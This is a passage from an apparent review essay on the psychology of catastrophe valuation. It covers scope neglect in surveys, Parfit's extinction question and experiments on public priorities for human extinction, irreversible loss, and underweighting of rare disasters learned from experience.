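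In the second study, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large one 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp, since their preference could have been sensible. Fear of riots or reinfection in a crowded camp doesn't seem to explain the results, because the large camps with hardly any clean water should then have scored especially badly, and they didn't.

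In the third study, 165 students acted as the head of a charity with $10 million to give for a new treatment. For each of three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, they stated the smallest number of lives the treatment must save to deserve the money. The required number rose with the death toll for 65% of the students, whose median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives. Another 28% gave the same number each time, with a median of only 100, so they were willing to pay far more per life.

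The students seem to have cared about the proportion of people saved. Preventing an accident altogether saves everyone it would have killed, whether that is 80 people or eight billion, so the result doesn't imply that people would undervalue preventing an enormous accident. A closer parallel to the large camp would be a safety measure that removes a small part of an enormous danger, for example by cutting the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.99%. People might well dismiss that as too small to matter, even if it saved more lives, in expectation, than closing a dangerous factory.

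### One case alone and two side by side

The students in the third study behaved differently when they could compare the treatments. The experimenters told them that one treatment would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. Most students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% ranked them by the proportion. (The reported share for the first group is more than 60%, but the reported percentages add up to about 110, so the true share may be nearer half.) The task also differed in drawing attention to the lives saved instead of the size of the disease.

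Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge a case on its own, from joint evaluation, in which they judge it next to others. Few people know whether a number such as 200,000 birds is a lot, but it is obviously more than 2,000. Someone who hears about a refinery fire in March and a possible global catastrophe in June evaluates them separately. An official who compiles a national list of risks evaluates them jointly and may give size more weight, though perhaps only because it would be embarrassing to ignore size when the risks are listed together.

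Kevin Boyle, an economist who worked on the oil-pond study with Desvousges and colleagues, makes a similar complaint in a foreword to the 2010 edition. He points out that separate groups of respondents have to give answers consistent with one another without seeing the alternatives, whereas shoppers can see the large packet next to the small one. He notes that people are more sensitive to size in surveys where they choose among several options, but says such surveys may exaggerate what people would really pay by more than the older kind did.

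A panel that included Kenneth Arrow advised the American government in 1993 that surveys of this kind should have to pass a "scope test", in which separate groups value different amounts of damage. The economist Richard Carson reviewed the evidence in 1997 and found that most surveys that had run such a test detected a difference. His finding seriously challenges the view that the oil-pond result is typical. Boyle, writing later, still considered sensitivity to scope difficult to establish.

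The two sides may disagree less than it appears. A survey passes the scope test if people offer detectably more for the larger amount, even if the increase is far from proportional. When a = 0.1, people would offer about 58% more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, and a large enough survey would pass. But at the same value of a, a toll 100 million times larger would weigh only about six times as much.

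### Feeling and arithmetic

Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich argued in 2004 that people value things in two ways, by feeling and by calculation. In one experiment, participants read that researchers had found either one panda or four in a remote region, and said how much they would donate to save them. Some saw each panda as a dot and others saw a cute picture of it. Those who saw dots offered considerably more for four pandas than for one, while those who saw pictures offered about the same for either number. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who judge by feeling respond mainly to whether there is something to care about, and people who calculate respond to how much of it there is. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2014), in *Scope insensitivity*, also treat this insensitivity to number as a limit of intuitive valuation.

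If they are right, a vivid account of an AI disaster might frighten people more without helping them tell a large disaster from a small one, so even someone who is terrified could neglect scope. A dry table might help them tell the difference without frightening them more.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that concern may even fall as the number of victims rises, beginning as early as the second victim. They call this "compassion fade". In an experiment by Ezra Markowitz and colleagues (2013), people who were not environmentalists donated more to help one panda than to help a group of eight. Environmentalists gave about the same for both, so even their donations did not reflect the seven additional pandas. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic used this idea to explain the world's weak response to genocide in Darfur, but conceded that the account "clearly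 needs further testing". *Valuing life* (2024) applies the same idea to nuclear weapons.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a 2007 experiment in which people gave more after reading about one hungry girl than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. About a thousand participants made hypothetical donations, and the new study found no such difference. It also found signs of publication bias in earlier research, meaning that journals had probably published the successful studies and not the failed ones. These results cast doubt on the stronger claim that people respond especially strongly to a single victim, but they provide little evidence about whether concern grows too slowly between a thousand deaths and a million.

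Real donations are also evidence against the idea that people care less when more die. Evangelidis and Van den Bergh (2013), in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, analysed the money given after natural disasters and found that it depended on the number of deaths and not on the number of survivors affected, although the survivors are the ones who can use the aid. In the accompanying experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cognitive Earthquake*, volunteers thought they should give much more when the death toll was high. These results suggest that people use the death toll to judge how serious a disaster is. But donations could rise much less than proportionally with the toll, so the results are compatible with a value of *a* well below 1.

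### The death tolls people remember

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara (2009) tried to explain the curve. As Olivola describes their theory in the British Academy Review (2010), people have no built-in scale for death tolls. They compare a new toll with others they remember, and how shocking it seems depends on its rank among them. Because most deadly events kill few people, a rise from 10 deaths to 20 passes many remembered tolls, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 passes hardly any.

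*Characteristics, Cause, and Severity Analysis for Hazmat Transportation Risk Management* (2020) lists about 370 fatal accidents in the transport of hazardous goods. Someone who knew only these accidents might, for example, judge any new one by the share of them that killed fewer people.

| Deaths in the new accident | Share of listed accidents that killed fewer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 52% |
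| 5 | 90% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 58 (the worst on the list) | 99.7% |
| 8 billion | 100% |

The step from one death to five takes up 90% of this person's scale, and the step from 58 deaths to human extinction takes up 0.3%. Because he judges losses against ordinary accidents, his scale has little room for anything much larger. He would rate extinction as the worst accident he had ever heard of, but hardly worse than the one that killed 58 people.

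Olivola and Sagara tested the theory in surveys in four countries. Sensitivity fell off more steeply in Japan and the United States, which have relatively few disasters with mass deaths, than in India and Indonesia, which have more. Those countries differ in many other ways, so an experiment by the same researchers provides better evidence. When they changed the mix of deadly events that people saw, the risks people would take with lives changed too.

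Choices about risk are an imperfect measure of sensitivity, however, because they can also reflect views about fairness. Someone who prefers an even chance of 200 deaths or none to 100 certain deaths may feel the second hundred deaths less than the first. He may also think the gamble is fairer, because all 200 people share the same fate, while the other option kills half of them and spares the rest. Rheinberger and Treich, economists who reviewed research on attitudes to catastrophe, explain that aversion to catastrophes can conflict with equity in this way.

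People also learn about most disasters from the news, which covers some kinds far more than others. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* describes a 2007 study of American television by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg. It found that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage. Viewers may therefore judge the size of a disaster without having heard of many of the deadliest ones in their lifetimes.

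If this theory is right, the dispute over the word "accident" has some practical importance. If the word makes people think of car crashes and factory fires, they will measure an AI disaster against those. If someone mentions pandemics and world wars instead, people will compare it with much larger losses, though still smaller than extinction. Olivola and Sagara changed which events people saw, not the label on a new event, so their experiment doesn't show whether one word can have this effect.

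### From rescue to prevention

Most of these experiments concern donations or aid for victims who are already in danger. Preventing a technical accident is different because people have to believe that the accident could happen and that the safety measure would work. They may also expect the company responsible to pay. In the oil-pond study, Desvousges and colleagues excluded the answer that oil companies should pay for the covers because they considered it a protest, but it is a reasonable view of an industrial hazard.

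The same team ran a second, little-noticed experiment that is closer to accident prevention. Shoppers said what they would pay to reduce the environmental damage from oil spills. Some were asked only about spills of less than 50,000 gallons, and others about spills of every size. The *Exxon Valdez* alone spilled about 220 times that limit. Desvousges later wrote that this study "produced similar results" to the one on birds. The experiment is direct evidence that people can overlook the size of an industrial accident when they decide what prevention is worth. However, it relied on the same kind of survey, and the team had to exclude 32% of the answers to its open-ended version.

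In a larger study, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) asked a national sample of American households what they would pay to prevent another spill like the *Exxon Valdez*. The answers can help to put a price on one accident, but they can't show how that price would change if the accident were a thousand times larger.

Money is a poor measure for the largest accidents, because a household that would pay $80 to prevent 80 deaths can't pay 100 million times as much to prevent eight billion. A better experiment would ask people to choose between two equally priced safety measures. One might remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 80 people, and the other a 1 in a million chance of one that kills 80,000. The expected loss is 0.08 deaths in both cases. If people believed both probabilities and still usually chose the first measure, they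 would be giving the number of deaths less than proportional weight. This experiment still wouldn't test how people judge permanence, because a society can recover from either accident.

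## Experiments on permanent loss and human extinction

Psychologists testing whether people overlook permanence have mostly used a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

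With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone would cause 80 million more. Someone who counts only deaths will find the difference between peace and the smaller war 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. To agree with Parfit that the second difference is greater, one has to care about something besides the deaths of those last 80 million people.

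Parfit's reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. He thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would regret the loss of all future happiness. Others care little about that total but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. So a person can think extinction uniquely bad without believing that the world should contain as many happy people as possible.

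### The public's answers to Parfit's question

Parfit offered no evidence about what most people think, and nobody tested his prediction for 35 years. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, then asked members of the public an amended version of his question, as part of a project with about 2,500 participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and didn't specify the cause of the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% to make human recovery more plausible.

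In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad, and when asked whether it needs to be prevented, they gave an average answer of 6 out of 7. The main studies tested whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead.

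Each participant received one of five versions at random. The table shows the percentage who thought the final step, from 80% to 100%, was the greater one.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people (control) | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Control, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
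| Control, with a very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Parfit had predicted the majority's view correctly. Schubert and colleagues used the other versions to try to explain it. They suspected that people feel so strongly for the victims that they concentrate on the immediate deaths, and they expected this feeling to be weaker for zebras. More people did judge the final step to be the greater one when the victims were zebras, but they weren't necessarily thinking more clearly. Many people may care about zebras mainly as a species and about humans mainly as individuals.

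In the sterilisation version nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children. This clearly raised the share of British participants who thought the final step, from 80% to 100%, was greater than the step to 80%. In America the increase was 10 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Across both countries, 39% found the final step greater in this version and 22% in the control version, so the effect is probably real but may be weaker in America. More than half the participants in each country still thought the step to 80% was greater, so sympathy for the dead can't fully explain that view. Universal sterility would also harm people who are already alive, because many of them want children and the youngest would grow old with nobody to look after them.

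These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including 17% of the British control group. The pattern is the same if we count those people too. The British figures for the control, reminder and good-future versions become 19%, 39% and 67%, and the American figures become 16%, 33% and 60%.

Among Oxford students, 37% found the final step greater in the control version and 77% in the good-future version. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, partly through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Of these 28 people, 24 found the final step greater even in the control version. The researchers infer that this judgement may be what motivates people to work on preventing extinction. But many of these participants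 had presumably already met Parfit's argument or one like it, so the judgement may also have come from joining the movement.

### How much the majority could care about permanence

Someone can give the majority's answer and still care a great deal about permanence. In a world of eight billion people, the step to 80% adds 6.4 billion deaths and the final step adds 1.6 billion. Let W be the additional badness of losing the whole human future, measured in deaths. The final step is greater only if:

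1.6 billion + W > 6.4 billion

So W has to be more than 4.8 billion. Someone who thinks the loss of the future is as bad as another four billion deaths will still choose the step to 80%, and it would be strange to accuse them of neglecting that loss.

For people who count every possible future life equally, W is far larger. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gives 10^16 future lives as a conservative estimate. With that many lives, the majority's answer would be right only if each future life counted for less than about one two-millionth of a present one. Matthew Rendall, writing about why extinction is bad, quotes a similar estimate that, judged by the number of people who would never live, killing 100% of people would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%.

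The answer also depends on whether the survivors would recover, which the control version doesn't say. Let p be the chance that they recover, and suppose that if they don't, the whole future is lost anyway. The step to 80% then costs 6.4 billion + (1 − p)W, and the final step costs 1.6 billion + pW. The final step is greater only if:

(2p − 1)W > 4.8 billion

If p is 50% or less, this can never be true, no matter how large W is. So a person who values the distant future enormously should agree with the majority if they think a world that had lost four-fifths of its people would probably never recover. The reminder mentioned that recovery was possible, and the good-future version said that it would definitely happen, so some of the increase in those versions could be due to this information and not to greater concern for the future.

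Scope neglect could produce the same answer. On the curve for death tolls with an exponent of 0.3, 6.4 billion deaths seem about 94% as bad as eight billion, so scope neglect alone would make the final step look small, even without any neglect of permanence. None of the five versions keeps the toll at 80% and changes only the survivors' future, for example by making them all sterile in one case.

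### What the reminder corrected

The best evidence of neglect is the effect of the reminder, because it contained little that most adults don't already know. Participants read that they should remember the long-term consequences, and that humanity could have a long future if some people survived but would have none if everybody died. This roughly doubled the proportion who found the final step greater, which suggests that some people in the control group hadn't thought about the future at all.

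In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert (2019) concludes that people's views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable". He notes that small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, but thinks the effect may be especially large here because the questions are hard and most people have barely thought about them. In both countries, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone resists a tempting first answer, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That fits the idea that people overlook the future when they answer quickly, though it is only a correlation.

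But the reminder also printed "the long-term consequences" in bold, which hinted at the answer the experimenters had in mind, and some participants may have given it for that reason. A reminder to think of the victims and their families might have pushed answers the other way, but the study didn't test one. Even after reading that extinction would end humanity's future, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the step to 80% was greater. On these figures, simple forgetfulness accounts for about 27 percentage points of the British answers and 21 of the American ones.

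The further rise in the good-future version is harder to describe as people correcting an oversight. In that version, the future had no war, crime or depression, so people had more to lose. In the preliminary study, participants on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). A pessimist can fully consider the long term and still conclude that humanity would lose little by missing it.

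### How likely extinction has to be before it comes first

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied priorities more directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They ran four studies in the United States and one in China between July 2022 and March 2024. About two-thirds of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and between 6% and 9% said it would be good. Given a list of reasons why it would be bad, Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first two reasons concern permanence, so people seem to recognise its importance when a questionnaire mentions it.

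The researchers asked people how likely extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority of governments and society.

| Median answer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 5% | 15% |
| Chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |

The differences between the countries were not statistically significant. In the American sample, 71% of people required a higher chance than they thought existed, compared with 64% in the Chinese sample. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths over the century, or four million a year. A 30% chance means 2.4 billion over the century.

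These percentages are probably rough. Another American group in the same project gave a median of 12%. According to the preprint *End of world beliefs are common*, a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime, though "the end of the world" can mean something quite different from human extinction.

People's priorities also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. The median respondent thought that 11% of the world's income should go towards reducing it and guessed that 2% did. But when a later American sample ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth.

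| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.3 |
| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.7 |

Students in the experiment on disease treatments paid more attention to the number of lives saved when they saw the treatments side by side. Here, however, a side-by-side comparison seems to have led people to give the largest loss lower priority. Perhaps people put healthcare and poverty first because the need is certain and they can see what the money would buy.

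People also disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction, which the average of 5.3 doesn't show. The ranks for extinction had a standard deviation of 2.7, while random ranks from one to eight would have one of about 2.3. Many people must therefore have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

Car crashes are the only ordinary accidents on the list, and they ranked last. This is evidence against the crudest form of impact neglect, in which people worry about the end of humanity roughly as much as about a car crash. But a ranking can't show how much more important people think extinction is, and several causes people associate with extinction, such as nuclear war, need not be accidents.

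### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction clearer by having people consider a smaller disaster first. They recruited a thousand Americans and asked half of them to imagine a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million people. These participants said how likely the disaster would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. Both halves then answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in the world. The median answer for the world was 20% in the control group and 9.5% among those who had first considered the city.

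That is a large drop, but much smaller than it would be if people went by expected deaths. Eight billion is 8,000 times one million, so they would require a probability 8,000 times lower for the world than for the city.

| Chance required for the city | Proportional chance for the world |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%) |
| 10% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 800,000 |

Even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should put the world first once the chance of extinction reaches 0.0125%. The median answer of 9.5% is 760 times higher. Part of the gap may come from the answer scale, which ran from 0% to 100% and may have discouraged answers as small as 0.0125%. People may also think that a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction is too small for a government to reduce. But it is hard to explain a factor of 760 this way, and the result resembles the flat curves in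 the death-toll experiments.

The participants then chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on healthcare, education, law and order, transportation or homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly favouring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction). Thinking about the city had changed the probability that people said they required, but it did not significantly change their spending preferences, which averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 in the control group.

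In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants first took a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value. One example showed that preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption was worth the cost because the eruption could kill thousands of people. The course included three practice problems, and 85% of the participants solved at least two. The researchers then told them to use the method to answer questions about extinction.

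The course made no detectable difference to the required probability (a median of 22% without it and 20% with it) or to the average priority (−0.68 without it and −0.69 with it). The only clear change was a fall in the estimated chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%. As a result, the proportion of people who thought extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority rose from 61% to 77%. Perhaps the lessons on probability made people more cautious about giving high estimates.

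Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, may have been reasoning in roughly this way already, or may have fairly fixed priorities. The second explanation fits the results poorly, because the course reduced the expected deaths at the median estimates from 960 million to 400 million, but people didn't give preventing them a lower priority. The course also couldn't settle what number to multiply by, since people still have to decide whether the harm of extinction is eight billion deaths or also includes everyone who would never be born.

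Priorities may also not be fixed. The two control groups, both recruited through the same website within about two months, answered on the same scale about the same five issues. The first averaged 0.54, leaning towards preventing extinction, while the second averaged −0.68, leaning away from it. This gap is about twelve times as large as the effect of thinking about the city. One possible cause is that the first group had just read about a risk that, if it happened, would certainly kill everyone in the world. If so, a vivid scenario may affect priorities more than arithmetic does.

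### Concern for people now alive

Many philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist can't suffer from missing out on life, so on this view extinction is bad because of what it does to those who do exist. The majority's answer to Parfit's question would then be correct, because 6.4 billion deaths are worse than 1.6 billion. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how much concern for people now alive explains their results.

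Concern for the living justifies the answers about permanence better than it justifies the answers about size. Everyone in the imaginary city and in the rest of the world is alive, so a person-affecting view gives no reason to depart from the ratio of 8,000. It also doesn't make a 5% chance of extinction minor, since 400 million expected deaths is a great many even without counting the unborn. Timing matters somewhat, because few of today's adults would still be alive if extinction came in the 2090s, and a person who cares only about them could reasonably prefer better hospitals now.

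Most of the public don't seem to hold a strict person-affecting view. The promise of a wonderful distant future persuaded large majorities in both countries, and it would have had no effect on people who held that view. At most 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans in the version with this promise answered as the view requires, and some of them may have doubted the story.

People don't seem to be classical utilitarians either. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. People may instead value the continuation of humanity for its own sake. In a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people prefer a long future with few people at a time, such as a million people for 300,000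 years, to a shorter and more crowded one. This preference is closer to the view of Parfit's second group, who would regret the loss of future science and art, than to that of his utilitarians.

Parfit rejected person-affecting principles because of the non-identity problem. Which people are born depends on when their parents conceive them, and a large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children. Suppose people today use up the Earth's resources and leave their descendants poorer. After a few generations, the people alive would be different from those who would have lived under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the waste made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Under a person-affecting principle, the waste harmed none of them, although most people would say the careful policy was better. Parfit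 concluded that we have to judge such choices by the quality and number of lives, whoever lives them.

But counting lives in this way can imply that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the "Repugnant Conclusion". He looked for a theory that would avoid both difficulties and admitted that he had failed to find one. Psychologists therefore can't treat Parfit's answer to his own question as correct and score other answers as biased.

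### Permanent losses short of extinction

There are few experiments on how people judge irreversible harm of any kind. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project on public views of extinction that began in May 2025, calls the existing literature "scanty". *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* distinguishes two ways such harm can matter. It can close off options that are worth keeping open, and it can destroy something that is different in kind from anything that could replace it.

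*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested whether people keep their options open when they expect to learn more, as Claude Henry's argument predicts. Participants chose a portfolio and later made an investment decision, and their choices strongly supported the prediction. So people can understand the value of flexibility, at least when the stakes are money and they are making the decisions themselves. The experiment has little bearing on how they would judge a permanent loss.

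The most relevant study of permanent loss is on animals. Lean, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, asked whether people become more willing to let a species die out if someone promises to bring it back. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because the consequences seem less serious. The question became practical in April 2025, when the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had resurrected the dire wolf by editing grey wolf genes. Within two days, the American Interior Secretary cited the announcement as a reason to weaken environmental protection laws.

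Lean and colleagues gave 363 Americans a story about a large infrastructure project that would wipe out either the dusky gopher frog or the salt marsh harvest mouse. In some versions the company offered to compensate by conserving other species, and in others it offered to recreate the lost species through genetic engineering. Participants said how much they agreed that the extinction was justified. The offer to recreate the species made no detectable difference to their answers.

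If permanence mattered greatly to people, they should accept the loss more easily when somebody offered to reverse it. But many participants may not have believed the offer. Their doubt would have been reasonable, because biologists and philosophers generally agree that editing a related animal's genes does not recreate the original species. The control group's company also offered something in return, so the study compared two kinds of compensation rather than a permanent loss with a temporary one.

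Among the people who read about genetic engineering, those who thought it would work were more likely to find the extinction justified. This could mean that permanence mattered to them and they worried less because they thought the loss was reversible. It could equally mean that people who liked the project wanted to believe the genetic engineering would work. Researchers could settle this by randomly telling some participants that the technique had already succeeded with similar species and others that it had failed. Even that experiment would not test how people judge accidents, because the company in the story knows from the start that its project will wipe out the species.

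## Experiments on rare disasters and near misses

In the experiments on death tolls and extinction, participants read about losses that a researcher had already put into numbers. In everyday life people mostly judge a danger by what has happened to them and around them, and a rare disaster usually hasn't happened. If a plant has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, the chance that someone who works there for 20 years never sees one is:

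0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Of a thousand such workers at separate plants, about 818 would see no failure, 165 would see one and 17 would see more than one. A worker who went only by his own record would put the yearly chance at zero if he had seen no failure and at 5% if he had seen one. The thousand estimates would average about 1%, but most would be too low and none would be correct. A worker would need about 69 years to have an even chance of seeing a failure.

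A record with no failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the yearly chance of a failure were 14%, about one worker in twenty would see none in 20 years. An industry can get better evidence by pooling its records, because a hundred plants with a 1% yearly chance would have about 20 failures in total over the same period.

### Reading the odds and sampling them

The same statistic can mean different things to people with different experience. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A parent may know this only from a website, while a doctor has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen one have a seizure afterward. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to explain why the parent and the doctor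 might disagree about vaccination.

They tested the idea on 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read the possible outcomes of each option and the odds. The other half saw only two buttons. Each click drew one of that button's outcomes at random, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for money. Four of the six problems offered a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed amount.

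| Gamble | Certain alternative | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The bottom row resembles a choice between paying for a precaution and risking a disaster. Most students who read the odds accepted the small certain loss. Most who sampled took the gamble, although it was slightly worse on average. Sampling also made a rare prize less attractive, so the students hadn't simply become bolder. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

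Part of the explanation is that the students stopped early. They clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times on each button, and a loss with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. Of the 25 students who sampled the gamble in the bottom row, twelve saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Six of the other thirteen took it. The students also seem to have relied more on their most recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

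People who read the odds tend to err the other way. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices of this kind, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The formula they proposed in 1992 is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the probability, and γ was about 0.69 for losses in their data, so a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4%. One likely reason for this overweighting is that the unlikely outcome takes up as much space in a written description as the likely one, and even a remote possibility can make people vividly imagine a disaster. The formula gives a 1 in a million chance a weight of about 72 in a million, but this extrapolates far beyond the original data. Kahneman and Tversky thought people sometimes ignore very small chances altogether.

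Overweighting small chances could partly offset the neglect of size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 80 deaths and a 1 in 1 million chance of 80,000 deaths have the same expected loss. Someone whose concern follows the flat curve for death tolls, with an exponent of 0.3, would value removing the second risk only 0.8% as much as removing the first. If they also weight the probabilities by this formula, the figure rises to about 7%, which is still far too low.

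### How much small samples explain

A person who has never encountered a disaster can't give it weight, and it seems harsh to call that a bias. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could account for the Technion result, because people who draw small samples usually see rare events less often than the true odds imply. If they are right, telling people the true frequency should correct most of the underweighting. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, maintain that sampling error is not the full explanation.

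Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 datasets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling, and compared these with about 31,000 choices from descriptions. The average gap was much smaller than in the original study, at 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices that favoured or avoided the rare event and 13.4 points when they counted choices that prospect theory predicts. The gap was about 20 points where one option was certain, and by the first measure it almost disappeared where both options were risky. They found slight signs of publication bias, but correcting for it didn't change the result.

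Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of the trials in which people decided for themselves when to stop, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But when Wulff and colleagues picked out trials in which the sampled frequency was within a tenth of the true one, the gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough data. Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error still found an average gap of 14.8 points. The usual gap for choices with a certain option is 20 points, which would make small samples responsible for only about a quarter of it, but this comparison is too crude to trust because individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and some of the methods changed how people sampled. The evidence that people rely on recent draws is weaker still. Ten of 21 studies found it, nine didn't, and two found that people relied more on the earliest draws.

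None of this is direct evidence of impact neglect. A student who risks losing 32 points may think the loss unlikely, or may not mind it much, and we can't tell which from the choice. There is even some evidence that people take the size of an outcome into account. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, 250 students at the University of Alberta learned about gains and losses by clicking on pictures of doors, and they underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme.

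### The three villages

If people have too little experience of disasters, giving them more information about disasters elsewhere may not help. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, reported that regular summaries could make people give a rare event even less weight than before.

Ben Newell and colleagues then built a computer game with three villages for a study in *Nature Climate Change*. Players, mostly university students, chose where to live in each of 400 rounds and earned points for every round without a disaster. One village was safe but gave fewer points. In the second, disasters were fairly common but hit few houses. In the third, they were rarer but hit most of the village, so the risk to any one house was the same as in the second. Players knew these odds from the start. Some learned only whether their own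 house had been hit, others heard about their whole village, and others about every village.

The players with the most information took the most risks. In an article for UNSW (2015), his university, Newell wrote that full reports seemed to remind people that most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky places. He cited similar cases outside the laboratory, including house sales after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which suggested that new buyers thought the risk was lower as information about earthquakes spread.

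But Newell's team found no such effect when they repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 242 participants and a preregistered prediction. Players with reports from every village took no more risks than those with reports from their own. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the failed replication in an appendix to *The day after the disaster*. The original result is therefore poor evidence that publicity about rare disasters makes people careless.

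The game is more useful for testing how people react to the size of a disaster. Liang and colleagues pooled seven experiments with 841 players. In one risky village, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the other, it struck once in 10 rounds and hit 9%. Any house in either village therefore had a 0.9% chance of being hit in each round. Players chose the two villages about equally often, which makes sense if they cared only about their own points.

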